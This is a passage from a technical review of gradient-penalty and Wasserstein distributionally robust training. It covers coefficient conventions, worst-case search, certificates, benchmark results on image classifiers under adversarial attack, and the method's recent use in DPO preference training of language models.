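Suppose the intended radius is ρ = 0.5 in Euclidean distance and the network has G = 0.2 after a short period of ordinary training. Then c = ρ/(2G) = 1.25, and the corresponding Lagrange multiplier is λ = G/(2ρ) = 0.2. If training later halves G, c must double to 2.5 to keep the same radius.

The trainer should also check that the linear approximation holds at this radius. Moving each input by ρgᵢ/G should raise the average loss by about ρG, here 0.1. If the loss rises by 0.2 instead, curvature matters and the coefficient does not correspond to the intended radius. A rise close to 0.1 is weaker evidence that the approximation holds, since moving the inputs in some other direction may raise the loss more.

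Units are another source of error. Many pipelines divide pixel values by their standard deviation, about 0.25 for CIFAR-10. The gradient with respect to the scaled input is then a quarter as large, so the coefficient must be 16 times as large to describe the same change in pixels.

Published coefficients follow several conventions. In the table, λ′ is each source's own symbol.

| Source | Term as written | Transport price λ |
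|---|---|---|
| Etmann | λ′‖g‖² | 1/(4λ′) |
| Finlay and Oberman | (λ′/2)‖g‖² | 1/(2λ′) |
| García Trillos and García Trillos | squared transport distance divided by λ′ | 1/λ′ |
| Sinha and colleagues | γ times squared distance | γ |

Finlay and Oberman's settings of 0.1 and 1 therefore correspond to λ = 5 and λ = 0.5, if we ignore curvature. They also prove that the penalty bounds the penalised worst case from above if its coefficient is 1/(4λ − 2L), and they suggest that L need not be known, because tuning the coefficient absorbs it. This is adequate for tuning but doesn't guarantee the bound, since L changes with the weights and a fixed coefficient may stop being large enough.

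### Searching by gradient ascent

Sinha and colleagues fix the price and minimise the penalised form itself:

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ max over δ of [ ℓ(θ; xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) − λ‖δ‖² ].

Their algorithm starts from a training input, takes several gradient-ascent steps on the bracketed expression, and then updates the weights with the ordinary weight gradient at the moved input. Changing the weights also changes which input maximizes this expression, but at a maximum that shift has no first-order effect on the value, so the algorithm needs no second derivatives.

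The search is reliable if the multiplier λ on the transport cost is large enough relative to the curvature of the loss, because the bracketed expression then has a single peak. Sinha and colleagues give the condition as γ ≥ L, where γ is their multiplier and L bounds the curvature of the loss, for transport costs that curve upwards at a rate of at least 1. Plain squared distance curves at rate 2, so the condition becomes 2λ > L.

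With step size 1/(2λ), the ascent takes a simple form:

new δ = g(x + δ)/(2λ).

Each step multiplies the distance to the best move by at most L/(2λ). In the regression example with β = 2, residuals of ±1 and λ = 40, this factor is 0.1. The first three steps give moves of 0.05, 0.055 and 0.0555, and the exact best move is 0.0556.

Under further smoothness conditions, Sinha and colleagues prove that training approaches a stationary point at the usual rate for stochastic gradient descent on non-convex problems. An inexact search for the worst case adds a fixed error, and the guarantee weakens as the penalty on moving the data decreases towards the curvature of the loss. Their smooth units are exponential linear units, which replace the flat half of the ReLU with eˣ − 1 and so have no jump in slope.

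### One ascent step almost reproduces the penalty

The first ascent step from δ = 0 is g/(2λ), the move that the linear theory prescribes. If the trainer holds this move constant, the weight gradient at the moved input is

∇_θ ℓ(θ; x, y) + Mg/(2λ) + terms of order 1/λ².

The middle term is the weight gradient of ‖g‖²/(4λ), so one step of the right length gives the same update as double backpropagation, up to higher-order terms. In the one-weight example at λ = 40, the penalty gives a weight gradient of 2.600, one step gives 2.634, and the exact inner maximum gives 2.830.

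One step also estimates the worst case more accurately than the penalty does. The increase in loss minus the transport cost is ‖g‖²/(4λ) + gᵀHg/(8λ²) plus smaller terms, and the second term is the curvature correction that the penalty leaves out.

The trainer has to treat the move as a constant when differentiating the loss. Differentiating through the move without subtracting the transport cost doubles the penalty, because the loss on the moved inputs rises by ‖g‖²/(2λ) and the transport cost would offset half of that rise.

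García Trillos and García Trillos describe a similar equivalence at fixed radius, for training on a mix of original and moved data. They give the original data a weight of 1 − ρ, which would shrink the first-order penalty to order ρ². The equivalence holds when all the weight is on the moved data.

### The certificate

The search also yields an upper bound on the worst-case loss of the true distribution. For a bounded loss, Sinha and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − e^(−t), for all weights, radii and prices at once,

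worst-case true loss within radius ρ ≤ λρ² + average inner maximum on the training data + εₙ(t).

The last term, εₙ, shrinks like 1/√n but grows with the model's complexity. The paper acknowledges that this term may be too large for security-critical use and omits it from its plots. The same bound holds without εₙ for distributions near a given test set.

Their radius is a mean squared distance, so a value of 0.01 in their paper is a radius of 0.1 in the order-2 Wasserstein distance. The formula above already includes this conversion.

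Apart from εₙ, the bound is exact at the radius the adversary uses. In the regression example at λ = 40, every input moves by 0.0556, and the bound at that radius is 1.235, which equals the true worst case around the training data. At ρ = 0.1, the same λ gives a bound of 1.511, while the true worst case is 1.44.

### Experiments with the search

Sinha and colleagues first trained a tiny network on points in the plane, with labels that depend on distance from the centre. With exponential linear units and λ = 2, training with the worst-case search produced a nearly symmetric class boundary, but with ReLU units the boundary was lopsided.

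The MNIST experiment used a convolutional network with exponential linear units, 15 ascent steps and a transport penalty coefficient of 0.04 times the average Euclidean norm of an image, or about 0.37. Every method compared reached at least 99% accuracy on unaltered test digits. With this coefficient, the inner objective (the loss minus the transport penalty) was strongly concave for 98% of the training data. Distributionally robust training also resisted multi-step attacks better than ordinary training and three forms of adversarial training set to the same root-mean-square perturbation radius.

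With half that transport penalty, the inner maximization was no longer concave for over 10% of the data, and the methods became harder to tell apart. Compared with adversarial training designed for attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel, the Wasserstein method did better against small attacks and worse against large ones. This fits the theory, which gives no guarantee when the transport penalty is low.

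In the third experiment, a simulated cart had to balance a pole for up to 400 time steps. During training, an adversary shifted each next state towards a less favourable one. The table shows how long the pole stayed up, averaged over 1,000 trials.

| Test conditions | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Heavier pole | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Shorter pole | 245.2 | 400.0 |
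| Stronger gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 |

These are large gains under changes that the adversary did not simulate directly. But the controller was a lookup table, not a neural network, and the only comparison was with ordinary training.

### Time and memory

A rough count of the computation explains much of the difference in training time. If a forward pass takes one unit, carrying derivatives back to the input takes another, and computing the weight derivatives takes a third, then an ordinary update takes three units.

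| Method | Units | Relative to ordinary | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ascent step | 5 | 1.7 | |
| Double backpropagation | 6 | 2.0 | 1.14 (small MNIST network) |
| Finite difference | 7 | 2.3 | 2.5 (CIFAR-10), 1.6–1.7 (ImageNet) |
| Adversarial training, 7 steps | 17 | 5.7 | 5.3–5.9 (CIFAR-10) |
| Search with 15 steps | 33 | 11 | 5–10 |

The MNIST figure comes from García Trillos and García Trillos, whose network was probably so small that fixed overheads took up most of the training time. The figures for the finite difference and seven-step training follow from the hours that Finlay and Oberman report. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training took 2.06 hours, training with the penalty took about 5.2, and adversarial training took 10.8 to 12.1. On ImageNet, using four consumer graphics cards, the penalty raised the training time from 20.3 hours to between 32.6 and 33.9.

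They also found that the finite difference was about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks sized for MNIST and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks. The gain doesn't follow from the count, so it probably comes from software that runs ordinary passes more efficiently.

Double backpropagation keeps the intermediate results of both the forward pass and the first backward pass, which roughly doubles the memory for activations. The search for a worst-case input can discard the intermediate results of each ascent step once the input has moved, so it needs little more memory than ordinary training. Storing the full input Hessian would take 9.4 million numbers per CIFAR-10 image.

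The penalty also takes more computation when it covers the whole Jacobian of the class scores, because each class needs its own derivative. Etmann shows how to cut that computation by up to a third for ReLU and similar units.

### When the price is too low

When 2λ is below the threshold L, nothing in the penalty's value indicates a problem, and the search becomes a heuristic whose result can depend on the starting point, the step size and the number of steps.

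Both the penalty and gradient ascent can badly underestimate the worst case. Consider a logistic classifier with score 10x and a training input at x = 1. At λ = 1, the penalty is about 0.00000005. Gradient ascent from the training input stops after moving about 0.0002 and finds the same gain. The best move is 5 units long and gains 15 after subtracting the transport cost.

This failure also invalidates the certificate. At ρ = 1.5, taking the ascent's result as the inner maximum gives a supposed upper bound of 2.25, but a pointwise attack of size 1.5 raises the loss to 5.0. Sinha and colleagues suggest checking the Hessian at the training input as an approximate test of concavity, but this would not reveal the problem, because the curvature there is 0.005, far below 2λ = 2. At the class boundary it reaches 25. Raising λ to 12.5 makes the search reliable, but the bound at ρ = 1.5 then rises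 to about 28.

The guarantee for the search also depends on the choice of distance. If distance is the largest change in any coordinate, subtracting its square does not add downward curvature in every direction, so the bracketed expression can have several peaks however large the multiplier on the squared distance. Sinha and colleagues use a heuristic in that case. For the penalty, switching to this distance only replaces the Euclidean norm of the gradient with the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

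## Tests on image classifiers

An input-gradient penalty is only useful if the trained network withstands attacks that search beyond the gradient at the original image. Early tests used weak attacks or small radii, and their results were better than later evaluations support. More recent tests use AutoAttack. On ImageNet, the penalty's accuracy under this attack is within about five percentage points of adversarial training's if the network has smooth activations.

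### Transferred attacks on small images

In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) penalised the squared Euclidean norm of the input gradient with a fixed coefficient, as in the penalised form. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST digits, on house numbers from street photographs (SVHN) and on letters in many typefaces (notMNIST). Their main attack shifted every pixel once, by ε, in the direction that raises the loss. The baseline was adversarial training on a mix of original images and one-step attacks with ε = 0.3.

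When the attacked images came from a different network, the penalised network was generally the most accurate at large ε, although adversarial training was sometimes slightly better for ε up to 0.3. Ross and Doshi-Velez concluded that the penalty increases robustness at least as much as adversarial training. But the penalised network looked vulnerable to attacks on itself, and the images from those attacks fooled all the other networks equally well. On SVHN, they fooled even a network trained with both the penalty and adversarial training. An attacker could therefore defeat the defence by training their own penalised network.

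Attacks with many steps often made images resemble the attacker's target class, so the study used the judgments of eleven people instead of accuracy. On MNIST, they chose the target class as the most plausible label for 16.4% of the images made against the penalised network, compared with 2.0% for the ordinary one. On SVHN, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. The penalty may force an attacker to make changes that people can see, but a pilot study of this size is weak evidence.

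The accuracy comparison now means little because the baseline was trained only on one-step attacks. In 2019, Finlay and Oberman described the evidence for gradient penalties as mixed and said that none was yet competitive with multi-step adversarial training.

### Gradient size and image size

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues compared the penalty with a stronger baseline, but at a small radius. Their penalty was (ε/2)‖g‖_*, with the norm not squared. To first order, adding this penalty is the same as training on equal parts of original images and images attacked at radius ε. Their CIFAR-10 networks had six convolutional layers with ReLU units, and the baselines included seven-step adversarial training. The test attack also took several steps, with a radius of 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255.

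All of these methods gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. A network's average gradient norm also predicted its vulnerability almost exactly, regardless of the training method. These results are good evidence that the first-order term dominates at a radius of 1.3/255, but they provide little evidence about the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, which is about six times as large.

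The choice between the Euclidean norm of the input gradient and the sum of its absolute entries hardly mattered, because the two were almost proportional across the networks. This would be expected if the entries behave like uncorrelated noise of equal variance. The ratio between the norms changes with the number of pixels, so a coefficient tuned for one norm still needs rescaling for the other.

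Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also explain why larger images tend to make networks more vulnerable. In a single unit with d inputs, standard initialisation gives the weights a variance of 1/d, so a typical weight has size 1/√d. An attacker who shifts every input by ε in the worst direction changes the output by about ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d. The factor √d is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the same √d growth for deep ReLU networks at initialisation, almost regardless of architecture.

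Training could in principle remove the gradient's dependence on the input dimension d. An experiment tested this by enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side. The enlargement copied existing pixels, so it increased √d by up to a factor of eight without adding information. After ordinary training, the sum of absolute gradient entries still grew in proportion to √d, while accuracy on images without adversarial perturbations stayed the same. Adversarial training weakened the dependence, but accuracy began to fall at about the training strength where the dependence had nearly disappeared. High resolution is not harmful in itself, since on a 12-class subset of ImageNet, adversarial training gave a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness on the original images than on shrunken copies.

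They also found that, as training went on, the average gradient norm fell on the training images and rose on the test images. A value of G measured on the training set can therefore be too low for new images from the same source, so it is safer to use held-out data when measuring G to choose a coefficient.

### Larger radii and ImageNet

Finlay and Oberman tested the squared penalty at larger radii, using the finite-difference method described in the previous section. They trained a ResNeXt-34 with ReLU units at penalty strengths of 0.1 and 1. They then attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with four methods, including one that needs no gradients, and kept the most damaging result for each image.

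| Training on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.64% | 29.18% | 1.06% |
| Penalty, setting 0.1 | 93.55% | 75.08% | 29.59% |
| Penalty, setting 1 | 90.98% | 81.53% | 41.31% |
| Adversarial, radius 2/255 | 93.83% | 83.20% | 46.10% |
| Adversarial, radius 8/255 | 83.67% | 77.14% | 53.98% |

They put the advantage of adversarial training at about 5%. At a test radius of 8/255, the network adversarially trained at 2/255 leads by about that much, but the one trained at 8/255 leads by 12.7 points. The network trained at 2/255 also beats both penalised networks in every column. The penalty's benefit here is that training takes about half as long.

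Under Euclidean attacks, the strongly penalised network did better than the adversarially trained ones. An attacker had to move an image by 0.81 on average to change its label, compared with 0.74 for adversarial training at 8/255. The comparison favours the penalty because the penalty also used the Euclidean norm, whereas adversarial training used attacks that limited the change to each pixel. The penalised network was also less accurate on unaltered images, at 79.69% against 83.67%.

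The ImageNet experiment used a ResNet-50 and counted an answer as correct if the true label was among the network's five best guesses. The penalty raised this accuracy from 9.79% to 47.21% under adversarial perturbations of size 2/255, but only from 1.06% to 4.07% at 8/255. It lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 93.06% to 89.74%. The experiment included no adversarially trained network for comparison, so it showed that the method is computationally feasible on ImageNet but not that it is competitive there.

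Finlay and Oberman also tried to predict robustness without an attack. Suppose the correct class leads the others by a margin m, and ω is the largest error of the linear expansion within radius ε. Then no attack of size ε can change the answer if

(m − ω)/‖g‖_* ≥ ε,

where g is here the gradient of the margin. Since ω is not computable for a large network, they estimated it from samples. This gave eight upper limits on the error rate, for four defended CIFAR-10 networks at two radii. Three of these limits were lower than the error the attacks actually caused, and two were 100%. For the strongly penalised network at 8/255, the supposed maximum was 55.30% and the attacks caused 58.69%. Finlay and Oberman call these bounds heuristic, and nobody should use them as certificates.

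### Penalties on perturbed data

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Principled Learning Method for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Local Perturbations*, ask whether minimising the fixed-radius penalty yields a nearly optimal worst-case loss. They assume that inputs lie in an open, bounded set, that the gradient's average size is positive, and that the gradient changes by at most a constant times ‖x − x′‖ᵏ, with k between 0 and 1. For orders p > 1 + k, the approximation error is then of order ρ^(1+k). If the smoothness constant is finite, k is 1, so the theorem requires p > 2 and narrowly excludes the order-2 ball.

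If the set of losses is restricted further and the radius shrinks slowly enough, the worst-case loss of the minimiser of the penalised loss approaches the best achievable value as the sample size n grows. At p = 3, the bound from Kwon and colleagues requires the radius to shrink more slowly than n^(−1/4). Their bound on the excess ordinary loss includes the radius as a term, so this bound also shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/4), whereas the usual bounds for ordinary training shrink as n^(−1/2). They regard the slower rate as a trade-off for robustness.

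The theorem requires an open set, which solves the edge problem from the section on proofs only formally. A black pixel has the value 0, which is on the edge of the allowed range, so the range has to be enlarged to satisfy the theorem. The imagined adversary can then use pixel values that no image contains.

The results extend to training data that has already been slightly perturbed, as in Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and of their labels. Kwon and colleagues report significantly higher accuracy than their baseline models on contaminated image datasets. Random contamination is a milder test than an attack that searches for the worst change, but it may be closer to the data a deployed classifier receives.

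### Vision transformers and smooth activations

The strongest result for a gradient penalty comes from Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They trained Swin-B, a vision transformer with smooth activations, on ImageNet for 100 epochs, starting from an ordinary pretrained network. The penalty was the unsquared sum of the absolute gradient entries, which is the first-order term for a pointwise attack. Their objective was

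0.8 × loss + 1.2 × (4/255) × ‖g‖₁,

with g in units of the original pixels. Dividing by 0.8 shows that the penalty corresponds to a radius of 6/255, not the 4/255 of the test attack.

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack and the measured training time per batch.

| Training | Unaltered | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.75 |
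| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial, 3 steps | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

At a radius of 4/255, the penalty reached 92% of the accuracy of adversarial training in 63% of the training time. Weights of 0.6 and 1.4, which correspond to a radius of 9.3/255, raised accuracy under attack to 52.48% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images to about 76%. Under a 100-step attack at radii up to 32/255, the penalised network's accuracy was never more than 10 points below that of the adversarially trained network.

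Gradient masking does not seem to explain these numbers. Doubling the number of steps in most of AutoAttack's component attacks raised its success rate by only 0.02%. Attack images transferred from the adversarially trained network reduced the penalised network's accuracy to 63.59%, while the same attack applied directly reduced it to 54%. In the masked SOAR networks discussed earlier, the transferred attack reduced accuracy more than the direct one.

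Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also report a stronger adversarially trained network than the one in the table. It is a Swin-L, a larger transformer of the same family, and it reaches 59.56% at the same radius. That is about 8 points above the penalised Swin-B, though some of the difference comes from the size of the network.

The choice of activation had a very large effect. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a pretrained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLUs with GELUs or SiLUs, which are smooth functions of similar shape. They fine-tuned each version briefly, then trained it in both ways for 50 epochs. Each cell gives accuracy on unaltered images, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

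| Activation | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94%, 6.82% | 59.46%, 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34%, 30.00% | 59.34%, 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84%, 30.58% | 60.58%, 33.40% |

Smooth units improve adversarial training by one to two points and the gradient penalty by more than 23. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the failure with ReLU to the jumps in its gradient, which mean that gradient descent on the penalty has no guarantee. The missing bias derivatives described in the previous section may be a more specific cause. However, all versions used the same penalty strength, and Finlay and Oberman's ReLU networks trained without trouble under their settings. ReLU networks can therefore probably train with a gradient penalty, but not one this strong.

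Training smooth networks with a strong penalty is also sensitive to the choice of optimiser and learning rate. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues needed an adaptive optimiser and an initial learning rate of only 0.00001, and accuracy collapsed without them. This sensitivity may explain some of the earlier disappointing results.

One-step adversarial training has the same first-order expansion as this penalty, but on the same transformer it suffered catastrophic overfitting and the penalty did not. It was 0.8 points behind the penalty shortly before this happened, around epoch 43. By epoch 57 it had 52% accuracy under the one-step attack and 9.78% under a 100-step attack.

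On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and a perturbation size of 8/255, training with the penalty gave 77.74% accuracy on unaltered images and 39.60% under AutoAttack. The adversarially trained network reached 69.81% and 42.05%. This is a weak baseline, since Bai and colleagues list another ResNet-18, from the public RobustBench collection of robust networks, with 85.71% and 52.48%. The real gap under AutoAttack is therefore probably much larger than 2.5 points.

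The two robust transformers have similar derivatives at the original images, so these do not explain the remaining gap on ImageNet. The input gradient has an average Euclidean norm of 0.31 in both networks, compared with 28.7 after ordinary training. The average Hessian norm is 0.79 for the penalised network and 0.75 for the adversarially trained one, compared with around a million after ordinary training. But as an image moves in the direction of an attack, the gradient and curvature increase faster in the penalised network, which was not trained on those nearby points as the adversarially trained one was.

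These measurements also put the penalised network far outside the range where theory guarantees the approximation. The ratio of Hessian norm to gradient norm averages 2.15, and a change of 4/255 in every pixel of a 224 × 224 image has Euclidean length 6.1. Their product is about 13, but the rule Lρ ≤ 0.2G requires it to be at most 0.2. The penalty can evidently train a robust network even without a guarantee that its value is close to the true worst-case rise.

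Computing the penalty at perturbed images, as Kwon and colleagues' theory permits, changed accuracy under attack only slightly. Adding Gaussian noise to the images raised it from 51.66% to 52.04%. Training the adversarially trained network for one more epoch, with gradients penalised at attacked images, raised it from 56.12% to 56.49%.

Properties of the gradient other than its size also matter. In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a classifier so that the gradients of its class scores lined up with the edges in each image, without penalising the gradients' size. The classifier reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack and 76.80% on unaltered images.

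### First-order predictions against measured accuracy

Bai and colleagues used the first-order formula to predict how much accuracy an attack can remove. Suppose a network classifies 90% of images correctly, with an average loss of 0.2 on those images and 2.2 on the rest. The overall average is 0.4. If each newly misclassified image adds at least 2.2 − 0.2 = 2 to the total loss, an attack that raises the average loss to 0.6 can make at most another 10% of images wrong. With A for the ordinary accuracy, V for the average loss and W for the average loss on misclassified images, the general estimate is

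accuracy under attack ≥ A × (W − V after the attack)/(W − V before it).

The first-order formula gives one estimate of the loss after the attack. Bai and colleagues compute a second by moving the images once and evaluating the network on the moved images, and then take the lower of the two.

The step from loss to accuracy is less well justified than the formula implies. An image near a class boundary can become misclassified with almost no rise in loss. The proof excludes this by assuming that no distribution in the ball moves either the correctly classified images or the misclassified ones by a distance comparable to the radius. But shifting every image by the full radius would violate that assumption, even if no classification changed. The estimate therefore has to be tested experimentally.

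It does for pointwise attacks at small radii. The table shows results for one CIFAR-10 network from RobustBench, by Carmon and colleagues. The network classifies 89.69% of unaltered images correctly. Distance is the largest change in any pixel.

| Adversary | Radius | Measured accuracy | First-order lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 2/255 | 84.6% | 83.5% |
| Pointwise | 4/255 | 77.9% | 76.6% |
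| Order 2 | 0.5/255 | 87.7% | 80.5% |
| Order 2 | 1/255 | 86.0% | 75.5% |

Bai and colleagues made the same comparison for about 60 networks. The pointwise estimates, as a share of the original accuracy, were typically one to three percentage points too low at 2/255 and one to six too low at 4/255. At 8/255, the estimate for some networks was higher than their accuracy under AutoAttack, so it was no longer a lower bound. Bai and colleagues explain that 8/255 is outside the range where the loss is nearly linear for most of the networks, so the first-order formula understates the loss.

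The estimates are much looser for order-2 attacks, even at smaller radii. At 1/255, they are about 2 to 20 points below the measured accuracy. Part of this gap may come from the attack used for comparison, since a stronger attack would lower the measured accuracy.

The estimate takes about 1.5 seconds for 100 images on the largest networks, while AutoAttack takes nearly 40 minutes. This speed could make the estimate useful for monitoring a network during training at radii up to about 4/255. But the networks in this comparison had all been trained for robustness, which tends to make the loss more linear. For ordinary networks, the linear approximation is likely to fail at much smaller radii.

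### Training against order-2 attacks

The RobustBench networks lose more accuracy when the attacker can share its perturbation budget between images. At 8/255, their average accuracy is 57.66% under AutoAttack and 45.46% under Bai and colleagues' order-2 attack, which leaves already misclassified images unperturbed. Accuracy is higher when the order-2 attack uses cross-entropy (61.32%) or the difference-of-logits ratio (79.00%) as its objective, because both are poor objectives for such an attack.

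The ranking by pointwise accuracy also changes at order 2. A network by Wang and colleagues has the highest pointwise accuracy in the list, 70.69%, but has 55.17% accuracy at order 2. A network by Gowal and colleagues has a lower pointwise accuracy, 66.11%, but a higher accuracy at order 2, 59.34%.

In follow-up work, Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, fine-tuned five of these networks against order-2 attacks. They use the first-order theory to divide the attacker's budget between batches. If G is the root-mean-square gradient over the whole training set and G_B its value in one batch, the radius for that batch is

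ρ_B = ρ × G_B/G.

A batch with gradients twice as steep as average gets twice the radius. This avoids the problem with small batches described in the previous section, where every batch gets an equal budget. Before each update, the method estimates G from a fresh sample of 10% of the training set. The attack then takes 20 steps within the batch, so the method searches for the worst case rather than penalizing the gradient.

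Fine-tuning lasted at most 20 epochs and used only original CIFAR-10 images. The table gives accuracy before and after, at radius 8/255.

| Original network | Unaltered | Pointwise attack | Order-2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang (TRADES) | 84.92% → 83.71% | 57.05% → 59.99% | 42.99% → 50.53% |
| Chen and Lee | 86.54% → 85.44% | 60.14% → 62.12% | 43.76% → 53.42% |
| Gowal | 89.48% → 85.93% | 66.44% → 63.39% | 50.99% → 52.14% |
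| Cui | 92.16% → 88.88% | 70.92% → 68.71% | 53.16% → 58.02% |
| Wang | 92.44% → 91.45% | 70.62% → 69.19% | 52.14% → 55.93% |

All five networks improved against order-2 attacks. The first two, trained only on CIFAR-10 images, also improved against pointwise attacks. The other three, originally trained on large amounts of additional or synthetic data, lost between 1.4 and 3.1 points of accuracy against pointwise attacks. Bai and colleagues suggest that training from scratch against both kinds of attack might prevent this loss, but it would take far more computation.

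The gains at order 2 may be smaller than they look. The test uses the same kind of 20-step attack as training, with the same target, and a network can learn to resist one particular attack without resisting others. SOAR's accuracy fell sharply when the target changed. The pointwise figures also come from a 20-step attack and are a few points too high. The original TRADES network has 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 57.05% under the 20-step attack.

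### Attacks and distribution shift

Gradient penalties on image classifiers have been tested almost entirely against pointwise attacks. Bai and colleagues note that even papers that derived their training methods from Wasserstein balls tested them with pointwise attacks. Bai and colleagues' own experiments use order-2 attacks, but on networks trained by other methods. In 2023 they proposed training with the order-2 penalty ρG and left its evaluation to future work. It is therefore largely unknown how well a penalised image classifier withstands the adversary that its penalty approximates.

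An order-2 attack also differs from ordinary distribution shift. The attacker uses the network's gradients to decide which images to change and how, while a new camera or a different hospital changes images in ways that don't depend on the network. Accuracy under attack could underestimate accuracy under such a shift, or be irrelevant to it if the shift moves images much further than the radius. The more direct evidence is limited and comes mainly from Kwon and colleagues' contaminated datasets and Liu and colleagues' corrupted MNIST images, on which robust training made little difference.

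Bai and colleagues convert their accuracy estimate into a guarantee for unseen data from the same source, but the guarantee isn't practical for images. It requires the sample to be close to the true distribution in Wasserstein distance, which takes an impossible amount of data when inputs have as many coordinates as an image (see the section on proofs).

On ImageNet, the penalty lowered the transformer's accuracy on unaltered images by 6.4 points. That loss is acceptable where attacks are the main concern. For natural shift, the penalised network would first have to make up those 6.4 points, so it needs testing on data from the new source before anyone chooses it for that purpose.

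## Use in preference training of language models

Since 2025, researchers have also applied the penalty to preference training of language models, the stage that teaches a model which responses people prefer. Each training example consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, as judged by a person or by a reward model used in place of one.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns from these comparisons without a separate reward model. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward, and that the probability of preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards. For a model that maximises reward but pays a cost for drifting from a fixed reference model, that difference equals the margin

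m = β × ( log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] ),

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the cost of drifting. DPO minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−m)), which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones.

Suppose most annotators like short answers and most eventual users like long ones. The prompts and responses may be the same in both populations, but the preference labels differ. Since a data point includes its label, this is a distribution shift.

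### Wasserstein DPO

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, replace the average DPO loss with the worst case over a Wasserstein ball around the comparisons. At order 2, their algorithm minimises

average DPO loss + ρ × (mean of ‖∇_z ℓ‖²)^(1/2),

where z is the data point. The added term is ρG, and it comes from the limit theorem of Gao and colleagues.

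They also propose a Kullback–Leibler version, whose adversary reweights the comparisons instead of moving them. Each comparison gets a weight proportional to exp((ℓᵢ − average loss)/τ), where ℓᵢ is its loss, so a smaller τ concentrates the weight on high-loss comparisons. At τ = 0.005, a comparison whose loss is 0.01 above another's gets 7.4 times its weight.

The gradient penalty does not cover the shift in the example. A label has only two values, so the adversary must either flip it or leave it unchanged. If a flip counts as a move of length D, an order-2 adversary can flip at most a fraction (ρ/D)² of the labels, and the resulting rise in loss is of order ρ², which the first-order penalty omits. If a flip counts as an infinitely long move, the adversary can't flip any labels. In both cases, ρG covers only changes to the text with the preference held fixed. The Kullback–Leibler version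 seems closer to the stated aim because comparisons from a dissenting minority tend to have high losses and so gain weight, although mislabelled comparisons gain weight too.

### What the guarantees cover

Xu and colleagues prove that the fitted parameters approach the best robust parameters at a rate of n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. The theorem concerns the exact worst case, not the gradient penalty. It assumes a log-linear policy, in which fixed features determine each response's probability and training only changes their weights. It also assumes that the features vary enough in every direction under every distribution in the ball.

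The bound has large constants. With β = 0.1, ten features, parameter vectors of length at most 1 and 95% confidence, it becomes tighter than the assumed limit on length only after about 1.7 million comparisons, even in the best case. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, point out a gap in the proof, which bounds the sampling error for parameters chosen in advance but then applies that bound to parameters fitted to the same data.

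The theorem behind the penalty requires a radius that shrinks like 1/√n as the dataset size n grows, while the experiments use tuned constants such as 0.005 and 0.01. At any one dataset size, a constant can be written as a/√n for some a, but the theorem only describes the limit and gives no error bound at that size.

### Small moves in text

A language model receives text as tokens, which are whole numbers standing for words or parts of words, so the loss has no derivative with respect to them. Xu and colleagues therefore take the gradient with respect to the output of the embedding layer, the network's first layer, which replaces each token with a vector.

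A point near a token's embedding vector usually doesn't correspond to any token, so no user can type the perturbed input. Perturbing the vectors of a response changes the context the model conditions on, but the loss is still computed on the original tokens. To produce different text, the adversary has to replace a token's vector with that of another token.

This undermines the first-order term. If any two different texts are at least D apart, at most a fraction (ρ/D)² of the texts can be changed, the same limit as for flipped labels. Suppose D = 1, G = 0.5, ρ = 0.01, and the loss on any example can rise by at most 1. The penalty ρG is then 0.005, but replacing texts with other real texts can raise the average loss by at most 0.0001. The penalty may still be useful as a regulariser, for instance if a smoother model treats related words more alike, but the worst-case argument does not establish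 that.

The unit of distance is also arbitrary, because embeddings, unlike pixel values, have no fixed scale. Doubling every embedding vector and adjusting later weights to keep the model's outputs the same would halve the gradient and reduce a squared penalty to a quarter of its value.

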